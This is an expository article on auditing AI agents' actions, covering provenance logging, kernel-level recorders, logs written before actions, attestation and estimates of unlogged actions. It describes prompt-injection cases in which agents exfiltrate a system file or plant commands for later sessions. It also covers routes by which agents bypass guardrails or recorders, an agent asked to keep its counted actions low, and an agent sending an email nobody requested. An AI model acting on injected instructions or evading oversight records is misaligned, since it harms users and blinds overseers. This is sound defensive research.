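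Turning off the deliberate randomness does not fully solve this. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites work that attributes much of the remaining variation to the changing load on the provider's servers, which a customer cannot control. The load affects how the servers group requests, and this slightly changes the arithmetic.

The environment also has to be the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one and let a fixed program continue, with no language model involved. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this divergence. The snapshot had not recorded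 the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position as well, all 24 matched. The divergence did not affect the final scores in this test, and the researchers did not measure its effect on a real agent.

Real systems have more unsaved state. To rerun the price-list script fairly, the company would need the database as it was before the script ran, the supplier's page as it was that day, and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages. Editing only the agent's history also creates a mismatch. If the auditor changes 18.00 to 1.80 in the context but not in the database, the agent continues from a state that no real run would have reached.

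### Causing a failure and being responsible for it

Suppose four parties contributed to the wrong bracket price in another variation of the price list example. Changing any one contribution might have prevented the error, so all four could be causes. Deciding who should answer for the error requires facts that reruns don't provide.

| Party | Contribution | What a rerun could test | What responsibility also depends on |
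|---|---|---|---|
| The employee who set up the task | Wrote "Enter prices exactly as the supplier shows them" | Whether a different instruction prevents the error | Whether the employee knew that some suppliers price by the box |
| The outside company that runs the fetch tool | Moved the note about boxes to the end of a long page | Whether the error disappears when the note is beside the table | What the company promised about page layout |
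| The agent | Wrote 18.00 | Whether a corrected script gives the right price | Who chose the agent, configured it and agreed to answer for its work |
| The manager who approved the update | Approved three new prices | Whether a refusal stops the script | Whether the approval screen included the note, and whether checking units was the manager's job |

The manager's approval is the hardest step to test. A rerun can replace the approval with a refusal, but it can't show what the manager would have decided if the note had been on the screen. Working that out would also require a record of what the manager saw, which many logs lack.

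Chen and colleagues' definition already includes a judgment about duty, because it assigns blame to a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch, rather than to whoever made the error. This is sensible for a developer deciding which component to improve. Applied to the manager, the definition would blame someone who may have seen only three plausible numbers.

Two agents can also share the blame. For one run, Ma and colleagues concluded that blaming either agent alone would be wrong. The orchestrator had told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent had clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

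Most of these benchmarks accept only a component of the system as the answer, so the answer can never be the employee, the tool company or the manager. Some research considers a wider range of causes. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates an agent's own errors from defects in the task, such as ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments, and its human annotators agreed almost perfectly on which was which. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the component where a failure began and, separately, its underlying cause, which may be a badly written prompt or an outage at an outside service. An auditor who separates the two could name the script as the step that went wrong and still recommend that the company rewrite its instruction.

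## Tracing the effects of web fetches and executed code

A fair rerun needs the web pages as the agent received them and the database as it was before the agent's script ran, but ordinary agent logs often contain neither. Logging a page's address isn't enough, because the server can send different text to different visitors or on different days. A script appears in the log as a single tool call, but running it can change any number of files, database rows and mailboxes, and an agent with a scripting tool may take most of its actions through scripts.

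Wang and colleagues say the provenance of a tool call has to cover the tool, the format of its inputs, the argument values, the result, and whatever later used the result. The hard part to trace is the result for a web fetch, and everything that happened after the call started for a script.

### What to keep from a web fetch

The simplest log of a fetch contains only the address. The table lists five more records and shows what mistake the price-list auditor could make without each one.

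| Record | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|
| The full request, including language, location and account | The auditor opens the page as an ordinary visitor and sees prices per piece, but the agent was logged in as a trade customer and received prices per box |
| Every redirect | The log names this year's price list, but the server had redirected the agent to last year's |
| The time, and whether the text came from a saved copy | The auditor finds the note about boxes in an archived version of the page, but the supplier added it after the fetch |
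| The returned bytes, or their hash | The auditor can't show whether the page contained the note at all |
| The text that entered the context | The auditor finds the note in the saved page and assumes that the model received it |

The logged request should identify the account but leave out any password or session cookie, which would let a reader of the log use the account.

Many pages contain something that changes on every visit, such as a date, an advertisement or a session code. If the company keeps only a hash of the page, a copy saved one minute later may therefore not match it, even though the price table is the same. A second hash, computed from the extracted text, avoids some of these false mismatches.

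The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. Fetch tools often change a page before the model gets it, by stripping out the layout, cutting the text at a length limit, or having a smaller model summarise it. Suppose the company's tool passes the supplier's page to a smaller model with the instruction "List the prices", and the smaller model returns "hinge 4.20, bracket 18.00, bolt 9.50". The saved page contains the note, but the main model never received it. The fault was in the summarising step, which is a separate model call and needs its own record.

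A copy of the main model's next request shows what entered the context, and Dai and colleagues' proxy keeps one. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps a record of what entered the context, separate from the record that links model calls to their effects. The auditor also needs a saved copy of the page to tell whether the supplier or the fetch tool left out the note if it is missing from the context.

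### Recording below the agent

Once the script starts, the harness sees little more than what it prints. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is better placed, because a program has to go through it to start another program, open a file or connect to another machine. If the database and the mail server run on other machines, a recorder in the kernel might log the price-list script like this:

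```
10:02:11.42  start    process 4127 (python), parent 3980 (harness)
10:02:11.45  read     4127 reads update_prices.py
10:02:11.61  connect  4127 to database server, from local port 51514
10:02:11.79  connect  4127 to mail server, from local port 51516
10:02:12.02  exit     4127, code 0
```

These events confirm that the script contacted two servers, which its printed line doesn't prove. They don't show that three rows changed, what the new prices were or how the email was worded, because those details were in the data the script sent.

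Researchers built recorders of this kind long before AI agents. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, which records exchanges between processes and files, network connections or other objects at the points where Linux security modules check a program's access. It stores these records as a PROV graph. It also records details of network packets, so an investigator can match what one machine sent with what another received.

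Full recording with CamFlow added about 2% to the time needed to unpack and compile the Linux kernel and 11% to the running time of a simulated mail server. Throughput fell by 22% in the worst case, an operation on the Redis database. Users can reduce the volume by recording only certain programs or types of event, but this makes the record incomplete. Even full recording can miss activity. Later research found information flows that the Linux check points miss, and recent versions of CamFlow include a patch for this. CamFlow also runs after the other security checks, so it does not record actions they block. This is enough for tracing where data went, but an auditor may also want to know what an agent tried to do.

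By default, CamFlow doesn't record the content of web pages. When Pasquier and colleagues used it to record a download of Google's front page, it produced 12.45 kilobytes of provenance but none of the page's text, because they hadn't turned on the option to record packet contents. If a site encrypts its traffic, that option would capture only the encrypted data.

### Kernel recorders for AI agents

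Recent tools get around the encryption with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs when a chosen event occurs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains why eBPF suits agents. Operators can attach eBPF programs without changing the agent or restarting the machine, and a compromised agent has more trouble tampering with the programs because they run in the kernel. The programs can also watch functions in ordinary software libraries, including those that encrypt network traffic.

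Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption. Like the proxy's copy, an intercepted request shows which part of a fetched page reached the model. In one test, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent obeyed the command, read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server, as if this were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model concluded that the actions did not fit the task. The overhead averaged 2.9% over three programming tasks.

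AgentSight follows the agent's process and its descendants, but an agent can leave work for a process that is not among them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. An hour later, the system's scheduler starts the script, which connects to an attacker's machine. The agent may have exited by then, and AgentSight looks for effects only within half a second of a model reply.

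AgentLoupe gives each interaction with the model a number and has the kernel pass this label along:

1. The process that talks to the model gets the label, and any process it starts inherits it.
2. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label.
3. When another process opens or runs that file, however much later, that process gets the label too.

The labels linked the attacker's connection to the interaction that had produced the script. In a second test, an agent planted a command in a file of standing instructions, and an agent in a later session carried it out. The labels connected the two sessions. AgentLoupe slowed three programming tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It keeps at most about 128 kilobytes of each piece of traffic it captures, but it flags anything it cuts, so an auditor would know if part of a long context was missing.

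Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both attacks, which seems right, but they haven't run the two systems on the same attacks.

A third system, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), follows only processes and files. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, on two types of processor and with two ways of storing the labels, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%. Every run used the same chain, which Cui and colleagues knew in advance, so the result shows that the system handles this pattern reliably, but not how many effects it would catch in everyday work. The AgentSight and AgentLoupe tests provide no detection rate either.

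Agent-Warden also doesn't cover network connections, and its labels disappear when the machine restarts. For the price-list script, it would record the process and the script file but neither of the two connections that mattered.

### Dependency explosion

Kernel recorders can't see what happens inside a program. They have to assume that anything a process has read could have influenced anything it wrote afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, write an event as (u, v, t), meaning that u acted on v at time t. A second event depends on a first if

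v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂.

The rule finds a possible influence whenever something flowed into an object and that object later acted on something else. Many of these influences never happened.

This does little harm for a program that runs briefly. It does more for a process that runs all day, because m inputs and n outputs can produce up to m × n links. If an agent's harness has read 40 files and web pages and then written 25 files, the graph may contain 1,000 links, whereas Li and colleagues put the ideal at m + n, here 65. This is called *dependency explosion*. *HADES* (2024) notes that it also spreads between machines if the graph joins processes merely because a network connection existed between them. *ProGQL* (2025), which presents a system for searching such graphs, still calls it a fundamental limitation of the field.

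*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a staged attack that shows how hard it can be to trace malware to its source. In 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, one of which had a link to malware. An investigator who worked backwards from the malware through the standard Linux log got a graph with 354 edges. The graph included 225 connections, any of which might have delivered the file. Timing was misleading because the connection closest to the file's creation was to Google, and 21 harmless connections had been active between the malicious visit and the moment the browser saved the file.

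Their remedy, BEEP, treats each pass through a program's main event loop as a separate unit with its own inputs and outputs. This reduced the graph to 23 edges while keeping the path from the email to the malware. The table compares it with three other remedies.

| Remedy | How it removes false links | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by event loop (BEEP) | Separates a process into passes through its main loop | Under 1.4% more time and about 12% more log data, plus training runs for each program |
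| Splitting by task (MPI) | Separates a process by browser tab, user or file, as developers choose | Under 1% more time for most programs, but requires source code and a few annotations |
| Taint analysis | Follows individual values through the program | Programs run 2 to 10 times slower, or worse |
| Dual execution | Runs a second copy with an input changed and compares the outputs | A second run of the program |

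BEEP's weakness is its reliance on training runs. In one browser test in *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues found that BEEP lost part of a chain because their training runs had never used the Back button. MPI needs no training and lets investigators choose how to split a program's execution to suit their question. In a test case where a file server had exposed classified files, BEEP's graph had 962 nodes, while MPI's had 224 when split by connection and 78 when split by user. The split by user was more useful for finding out who had taken which files.

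Starting a new process for each script provides some of this separation automatically. If the agent's code tool keeps one Python session open between calls, that separation is lost, because a value that one call leaves in memory can affect any later call.

Splitting doesn't help with the model itself, because the model's whole context is an input to every call. In a browser, by contrast, most of the extra links are false, since a page in one tab has nothing to do with a download in another. Pirch and colleagues compare the context to a program's memory, and all four agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in it. Taint analysis would mark every word the model wrote as dependent on everything in the context. Of the four remedies, only dual execution carries over to agents, where it amounts to rerunning the task with one input changed.

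AgentLoupe limits the explosion and keeps the graph readable by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. But earlier prompts may still be in the context, so an auditor who searches only by the newest label could miss relevant text.

### From one script call to three rows and an email

The price-list auditor has to connect four effects to one tool call. The harness's log records the call, and the kernel's log records the process and its two connections. The rest of the evidence is in the database and the mail server.

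| Link | Records that establish it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call to process 4127 | The harness's log of the call, and the kernel's record of the process, its parent and its start time | Several scripts running at once |
| Process 4127 to a database session | The local port, 51514, in both the kernel's log and the database's connection log | A shared connection pool between the script and the database |
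| Database session to three changed rows | A change log with old values, new values and a session or transaction number | A database that keeps only current values |
| Process 4127 to the email | The local port, 51516, in the kernel's log and the mail server's log, with the message's identifier | A mail relay that many programs share |

A connection pool is a program that keeps a few database connections open and lends them to whichever client needs one. If the script goes through a pool, the database receives its queries from the pool's port, and every client of the pool appears to be linked to every change, which is another case of dependency explosion. Pasquier and colleagues propose a workaround for a similar problem on websites, where many page requests share one database. They add the web server's log to the provenance graph and capture the packets sent to the database, which together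 show which request led to which query.

Suppose a colleague notices the bracket price the next morning and corrects it to 1.80. A "last changed by" column then names the colleague. Without a change log, the database no longer shows that the agent wrote 18.00 or what the price was before that. The bolt's row still names the agent, so an auditor might conclude that the agent got only one price wrong. The quotes the sales team sent out at 18.00 would look like the team's own mistake.

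In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) recorded agents' actions on office tasks, compared them with the state the agents left behind, and found that the final state had no row for 38% to 41% of the actions. The share is high partly because Theodoro wrote many of the tasks so that later ones would correct, delete or undo earlier work. Still, an audit that relies on a database's current contents will tend to miss errors that somebody has already fixed. Sent emails are easier to audit in this respect, since a later message doesn't overwrite an earlier one.

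If the agent logs in to the database under the same name as a nightly import job, the change log still has all three new prices, but the account name doesn't show which program wrote them. The port and the time may distinguish the two programs. If those are missing too, the auditor has to match records by effect, looking for a change that resembles what the script should have done. Theodoro found that this pairs records of different actions that had the same effect. For example, if the import job also wrote 9.50 to the bolt's row that night, the auditor could not tell which program had made the change.

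A company can prevent most of this with little effort by giving each agent its own account and turning on the database's change log, neither of which requires a kernel recorder.

### From events to intent

Passing an identifier along with each call is the most dependable way to connect records from different systems. The harness already has a number for each tool call and could pass it to the script's process, which could include it in the name of the database session and in a header of the email. An auditor could then trace all four effects to the same call, even if several scripts were running and the servers' clocks were out of sync.

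The identifier is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. Here, that software is a script the model wrote, which could omit the number or copy another call's. In Theodoro's test system, a software library adds the identifiers at a point the model's output can't reach. AgentLoupe's labels have a similar advantage because the kernel attaches them without relying on the script. But AgentLoupe follows labels only on machines where it runs, so the company would still need the port numbers to continue the trace into a database run by someone else.

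When no identifier links a process to the call that started it, auditors can use timing instead. If the agent was doing only one thing, a process that starts a tenth of a second after the model's reply probably resulted from that reply. Matching by timing can easily pick the wrong call when several agents share a machine or a script waits before it acts.

Even a perfect link from an effect to a call does not show why the model made the call. *Agent libOS* links model calls through the tool and the operating system to their effects and lists any missing evidence, but it makes no claim about what caused the model's decision. It contrasts this approach with AttriGuard, which replays runs under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted material.

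Low-level events can't even show whether an effect was wanted. Bao and colleagues point out that adding a scheduled task is harmless or malicious depending on the request behind it. In the price-list case, the company had asked the agent to correct prices, not to announce them, so the email may have been the agent's own idea. But the kernel, the database and the mail server would have recorded the same events if the company had asked for an announcement.

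## Measuring how complete a log is

Suppose the price-list script changes the three rows and sends the email, but the harness crashes before it saves the tool call. The harness's log ends with the page fetch, and its hash chain still verifies. Engineers can try to prevent this loss by making the agent wait until a record is safely on disk. If they haven't, an auditor can try to estimate how many actions are missing.

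### No decision without a record

Many systems approve a tool call first and write the log entry a moment later. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that the call may then be running while its only record is in memory, where a crash would erase it. A system can therefore guarantee that the record will survive a crash only if it saves the record before approving the call.

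Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that saves the record first. The system, Oathpost, checks an agent's tool calls against a company's policy:

1. The agent's software sends Oathpost the tool call it wants to make, with a unique identifier.
2. Oathpost checks the call against the policy.
3. It adds its decision to a hash-chained log in a database and waits until the database confirms that the entry is on disk.
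4. Only then does it answer that the call may run, may not run, or needs a person's approval.

If step 3 fails, Oathpost returns an error instead of a decision. Under the *fail-closed* setting, the agent's software then doesn't run the call. Under the *fail-open* setting, it runs the call and saves a note that it did so without a decision.

Shaw caused 13 types of fault while requests were arriving at 30 a second. Some stopped, killed or froze the database, cut or slowed the network connection to it, or filled its storage. Others killed Oathpost itself, or killed or froze the policy engine and the cache it relies on. Shaw did five runs for each fault and five with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Oathpost returned a decision for 125,112 requests and an error for 29,166, and the other 1,668 got no answer.

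The software that sent the requests kept its own list of the answers it received, and Shaw compared this list with the log after each run. Every decision Oathpost returned was in the log exactly once, and the log contained no unrequested decisions.

Shaw also ran a control to test whether the comparison could detect missing entries. The database has a setting that makes it confirm an entry before the entry is on disk. With that setting on, Shaw killed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were missing afterwards, with at least one missing in each run. Every chain still verified, because the missing entries were the newest ones. The control shows that the comparison can detect a loss that verifying the chain can't. It also shows that the order of the steps is not enough by itself, because the entry has to be on disk when the database confirms it.

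The test found zero losses in 125,112 decisions, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the danger is concentrated in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault, and Shaw caused most types of fault only five times. Everything ran on one laptop, Shaw built both the system and the test, and no run included a power failure. The result is good evidence that the design works as intended when one of its parts fails, but it is not an estimate of how often the system would lose a record in a real company.

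### Decisions and executions

A log can record every decision without showing which actions were carried out. In Shaw's fault tests, 287 requests never got an answer although the log contained a decision for each, and one got an error although the log contained an approval. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those returned, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's own client software would have timed out. Under the fail-closed setting, that software would not have run those calls, so an auditor who treated every approval as an action would count some actions that never happened.

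Better engineering can narrow this gap but can't close it. The network can fail after the database confirms an entry but before the answer arrives, and no protocol can make the confirmation and the arrival a single step.

Shaw ran a further test of 17,810 calls through the client software to find out what the agent's software did with the answers. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval, but 65 fail-open calls were recorded twice, once as a decision and once as a note that no decision had arrived. Both records were accurate, because Oathpost made its decision after the software had gone ahead with the call.

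A similar gap exists between the agent's software and the tool. If the database changes the bracket price but its reply is lost, the software has no record of whether the change happened. Retrying might repeat the action, and stopping leaves the outcome unknown. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this by crashing a test system at chosen moments and comparing its log with a separate record kept at the target. The tests used proposals that models had made earlier, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

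One safeguard was an identifier that let the target detect repeated requests. Another was checking the target after a crash to see whether the action had taken effect. In 200 crash and replay tests, the system with all its safeguards never repeated an action, while the simpler versions did so 117 times. Without the check after a crash, the system still avoided repeats, but its log left the outcome unclear in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action. For the price list, this means that an auditor who finds a recorded approval should still check the database's change log.

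The design in *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) goes further by holding the action itself. A proxy in front of the tool holds each call until the decision is on disk, and a refused call never reaches the tool. Janus also has a client library, which relies on the agent's software to obey a refusal. If the software ignored a refusal and sent a payment, the log would contain the refusal, but only the payment system's records would show the payment.

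Arslan killed the coordinating process at every step of a set of test scenarios, 144 times in one mode and 81 in another, and each scenario still ended correctly. A different test killed the main machine's log writer and switched to a copy. One acknowledged write in 40 was missing from the copy, so a write can count as saved only once it is in every copy the company may later need to rely on.

Janus also shows how a complete record can be wrong. In a simulated lending office, a model read an application for 40,000 euros and declared the amount as 4,000. The decision log would hold every step of such a case, but every check would use 4,000. Worse, an earlier version of Janus could count a person's approval of a payment of 100 towards one of 1,000,000. An audit that checked each recorded verdict separately could not detect this, and Arslan found it only while designing the experiments.

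### What the waiting costs

Beshane's prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it did not wait for the disk and about 242 when it did. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

In Oathpost, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's log could record a median of 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across repetitions. Turning off the wait for the disk, which gives up the guarantee that the entry has been saved there, raised the median only to 59.6. Entries in a chain must be added one at a time, and each occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds. The disk took about 2.5 of those, and most of the rest went to communicating with the database and preparing the entry.

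Each customer has a separate chain, so four customers together could complete about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. Distance to the database matters much more. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second.

The other two systems also slowed down. Janus added a median of 5 to 13 milliseconds to a step under light load, and Xu's full system ran at about a seventh of the speed of the version with no safeguards.

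If each agent makes one tool call every five seconds, Oathpost's 58 decisions a second is enough for about 290 agents. The more serious problem is that a fail-closed agent stops whenever its log does. In one of Xu's tests, 75 of 100 trials ended without a resolution because the system could not write its evidence and would not finish without it. Companies may not accept this for routine work, which is presumably why Oathpost is fail-open by default. An auditor should find out which setting was used before relying on the log.

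### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

Saving a decision before acting on it, protecting a log from edits, and attesting to which software ran all produce records that an outsider can check, but each guarantees something different.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision saved first, as in Oathpost | Every decision that a client receives has a record | Whether the call ran, and calls that never went through the check |
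| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Later changes to recorded events are detectable | Events that never reached the recorder |
| Hardware attestation | A known program ran | Actions outside that program, and whether the program does its job |

A call that bypasses Oathpost leaves no decision to save. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sets out what it would take to close this gap. Suppose that only one component has the credentials to change anything within a defined boundary, and that it must get a sealed acknowledgment from a recorder before every change. Suppose also that nobody has stolen the recorder's signing key. Then every change m inside the boundary has a recorded event e with

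Seal(e) < Commit(m),

meaning that the recorder sealed the event before the change took effect. The proof takes a few lines, and the difficulty is in meeting the assumptions, which amount to complete mediation. The price-list script would break them if it contained the database password, so the company would have to keep the password in a gateway.

*Agent Flight Recorder* stores structured details of each action, including the proposed call, any approval, the command that ran and its effects. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Its developers tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone detected 9 of 10 edits and 9 of 10 deletions, missing the edit and the deletion at the end of the log. Grouping the events and committing to each group detected them all.

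The system publishes a fingerprint of each group of events on a public blockchain to catch an operator who shows different histories to different people. This would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, at the prices the system's developers assumed. The recorder adds about 48 microseconds per event. The fingerprints would not help with the crashed harness, but in a dispute between two companies over whether someone rewrote the log, they are stronger evidence than Oathpost's chain. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries in that chain before a signed checkpoint covers them.

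The developers suggest that hardware attestation could bring the recorder's log closer to complete. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a machine that can sign a statement of which program it loaded. If the gateway to the agent's tools ran inside one, an auditor could confirm that it was the published version, with its recording code intact. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but an agent with another route to the tools could still avoid it.

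In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built something similar for guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's inputs and responses for harmful content. They ran the guardrail and an OpenClaw agent in a trusted environment on Amazon's cloud. Each attestation covers the guardrail's code and a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. The check correctly failed in all 10 trials where they changed the guardrail's code and in all 200 where they changed the attestation or the response.

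Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as one that could run the agent without attestation. The attestation also doesn't show how good the guardrail is, and the content filter used here caught only 54% of unsafe examples. The developer's own agent is not part of the attested code, so if a flaw let it run commands inside the environment, it could bypass the guardrail. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) similarly notes that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools.

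Attestation could help answer a different question, whether the model that ran was the one the operator named. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, combined the hash of an action's recorded outcome with a signed measurement of the machine's state, including a stand-in for the model file. The check detected when Sokolov changed the model's measurement, replayed an old signature or substituted a false outcome. The experiment used a software emulation of the security chip, so it shows that the protocol works but provides no hardware guarantee. With a real chip, a company that runs an open-weight model could give an auditor good evidence that a rerun uses the same model as the original run. That evidence would not reveal any unlogged actions from the original run.

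### Counting what every log missed

Most logs an auditor receives will come from systems that never made the agent wait. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing such a log with a second record, but this can't reveal events missing from both. Theodoro tries to estimate how many such events there are.

The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch some more and see what share have marks. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

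For an agent, each incomplete log counts as one catch. Suppose a company has both telemetry, the records its software sends to a collector as the agent works, and the *end state*, the database rows and sent messages that exist afterwards. The telemetry contains 80 actions, the end state shows 60, and 48 appear in both.

```
share of end-state actions in telemetry = 48 / 60        = 0.80
estimated total                         = 80 × 60 / 48   = 100
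seen in at least one record             = 80 + 60 − 48   = 92
in no record                            = 100 − 92       = 8
```

The telemetry recorded 80% of the actions that the end state shows. If it also recorded 80% of the actions that the end state doesn't show, then the 80 actions it recorded are 80% of the total, so the total is 100.

Twelve of these missing actions appear in the end state but not in the telemetry, which is enough to prove that the telemetry is incomplete. The other eight are a statistical estimate, so nobody can say which actions they were. They might be harmless price updates, or they might be emails to customers.

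The estimate also assumes that actions missing from the telemetry are as likely to show in the end state as the others, which an auditor can't confirm from the figures. Suppose the agent took 100 actions and an outage lost 20 of them from the telemetry. The end state normally shows 60% of actions, so it should show 48 of the 80 recorded actions and 12 of the 20 lost ones. But if most of the lost actions came early and the agent later overwrote their results, the end state might show only 6 of them. The end-state count is then 54, and the estimate becomes 80 × 54 / 48 = 90. An auditor would conclude that 4 actions were in no record, when the true number was 14.

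### A live test

Theodoro's main experiment, from November 2026, used a working system whose telemetry could fail. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of agents handling tickets, with 316 to 353 actions per run. The programs that made the calls produced one set of telemetry, the services that received them produced another, and each set passed through its own relay. In the primary condition, both relays were killed at the same time and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later. A separate ledger, which the estimator could not access, held the true number of actions.

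On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from both sets of telemetry and from the end state. The estimator combined the two sets of telemetry into one list and compared it with the end state, as in the example above. It also gave a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true count in about 95% of runs. Theodoro chose the estimator and the pass mark in advance. The estimator would pass if the share of runs in which the interval contained the true count was reliably above 90%.

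| How the runs were scored | Intervals containing the true count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed the integrity checks | 269 of 277 | 97% |
| All planned runs, with the 23 excluded ones counted as misses | 269 of 300 | 90% |
| Same 277 runs, without the end state | 10 of 277 | 4% |

The first row passes. The second is inconclusive because its uncertainty range is 86% to 93%. How much to trust the result therefore depends partly on why Theodoro excluded 23 runs, most of them because a call was late or a program was slow to start. The experiment ran on a laptop, and according to its power log, most of the excluded runs happened either close to a time when the laptop went to sleep or during a period on battery power. Some runs with no relay failure had similar delays during that period. When Theodoro later scored the 20 excluded runs that had full records, 19 of the intervals contained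 the true count. The exclusions do not appear to have biased the result, but this check was done after the results were known.

The estimates were also accurate enough to be useful. Their typical error was about 4 actions, compared with 22 for counting every action seen in any record and about 14 for looking for missing numbers in the sequence of requests. The estimates were closer to the truth than the missing-number method in 223 of the 277 runs.

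The last row of the table shows that without the end state, the estimator undercounted by an average of 54 actions. It had only the two sets of telemetry, which had lost entries in the same outage, so their remaining entries matched closely. A second log of the same kind would be little help to a company whose collectors fail together. The experiment doesn't show how well the estimator would do with two sets that failed at different times.

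### Failures that the estimate does not reveal

Theodoro also ran four studies that simulated loss by deleting entries from complete logs of agents' work. They measured how often the interval contained the true count when something about the logs was wrong.

| Problem | With the problem | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, in an office task | 89% | 95% |
| The same, in an infrastructure task | 40% | 95% |
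| A batch tool whose actions no log lists separately | 76% | 95% |
| A log that loses all of a script's entries together | 47% | 95% |
| Actions invisible in the end state are lost a fifth more often | 19% | 95% |
| Outages that lose 12 actions in a row | 56% | 95% |

The problem with the batch tool is the most similar to the price-list case. The tool let the agent run a script containing many operations, but the logs recorded one call with the script's text. Theodoro had predicted that the agent would use the tool for 5% to 30% of its actions. The agent used it for 85.6% of its 1,283 actions, and a second model used it for 97%. The interval contained the true count only 20% of the time. Nobody had told the first agent to hide anything, and a script is a convenient way to do repetitive work.

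The estimator reported missing actions in nearly every test, with or without the batch tool, so that result did not indicate a hidden route. With the batch tool, the intervals were much wider, averaging 334 actions instead of 39. An auditor might notice that but couldn't tell from the width what had gone wrong. When each scripted action had its own record, the interval was again right 95% of the time.

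Loss that depends on the type of action is harder to notice. With a fifth more loss among actions that don't show in the end state, the success rate fell from 95% to 19%. The intervals barely widened, so an auditor would get an answer that looked precise but was usually wrong.

### Six conditions for trusting the count

Theodoro draws six conditions from these results. An auditor has to check them by examining how the company built its systems, because the estimate looks much the same whether or not they hold.

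1. There is no reliable counter to read instead. If one component numbers every action, its last number is the total. In the simulations, a counter did better than the estimate when loss was heavier among actions the end state couldn't show, but it failed when 5% of actions went around it.
2. The auditor can tell exactly which records describe the same action, usually from an identifier that is out of the model's reach.
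3. At least two logs list every action on every route separately, and a log doesn't lose a whole batch together.
4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others. The end state misses changes that someone later overwrote, while telemetry misses whatever happened during an outage.
5. Actions that the telemetry logs lose together are as visible in that other record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for outages that lose many actions in a row. Widening it raised the success rate for such outages from 57% to 95% in the office task, at two and a half to three times the width.

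The price-list company would fail the third condition because its harness has only one entry for a script that changed three rows and sent an email. The company could meet the condition by having its database and mail gateways record each operation with the tool call's identifier. Even then, four actions are far too few for an estimate, so the method suits a month of an agent's work better than a single run.

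The fifth condition is the hardest to check, and the live test may have met it partly because of its design. Its end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session and 81% of those from the last fifth, because later work overwrote earlier work. The sessions started at different times, so each outage hit a mixture of early and late actions. Overall, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that the telemetry lost and 60.4% of the others. A company whose agents all start at the same time would not get this balance. Theodoro calculates that if an outage removed only the first fifth of every session, the estimate would miss about one action for every three that the telemetry lost.

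The live test also covered only one system and one kind of outage, in runs of about two minutes. The runs drew on the same 216 recorded sessions, so they are not fully independent. A second system with different tasks and longer outages could give quite different results.

Nothing in the live test deleted or forged a record on purpose. In one simulation, Theodoro told an agent how its actions would be counted and asked it to keep the count low, but describes this as a weak test because the agent did not know which route was poorly logged. Forged entries are a more direct threat, since the interval never contained the true count when 5% of the lines in all three logs were forged. Capture-recapture is therefore a reasonable way to measure accidental loss, but an auditor who suspects tampering needs records that the suspect could not write to.
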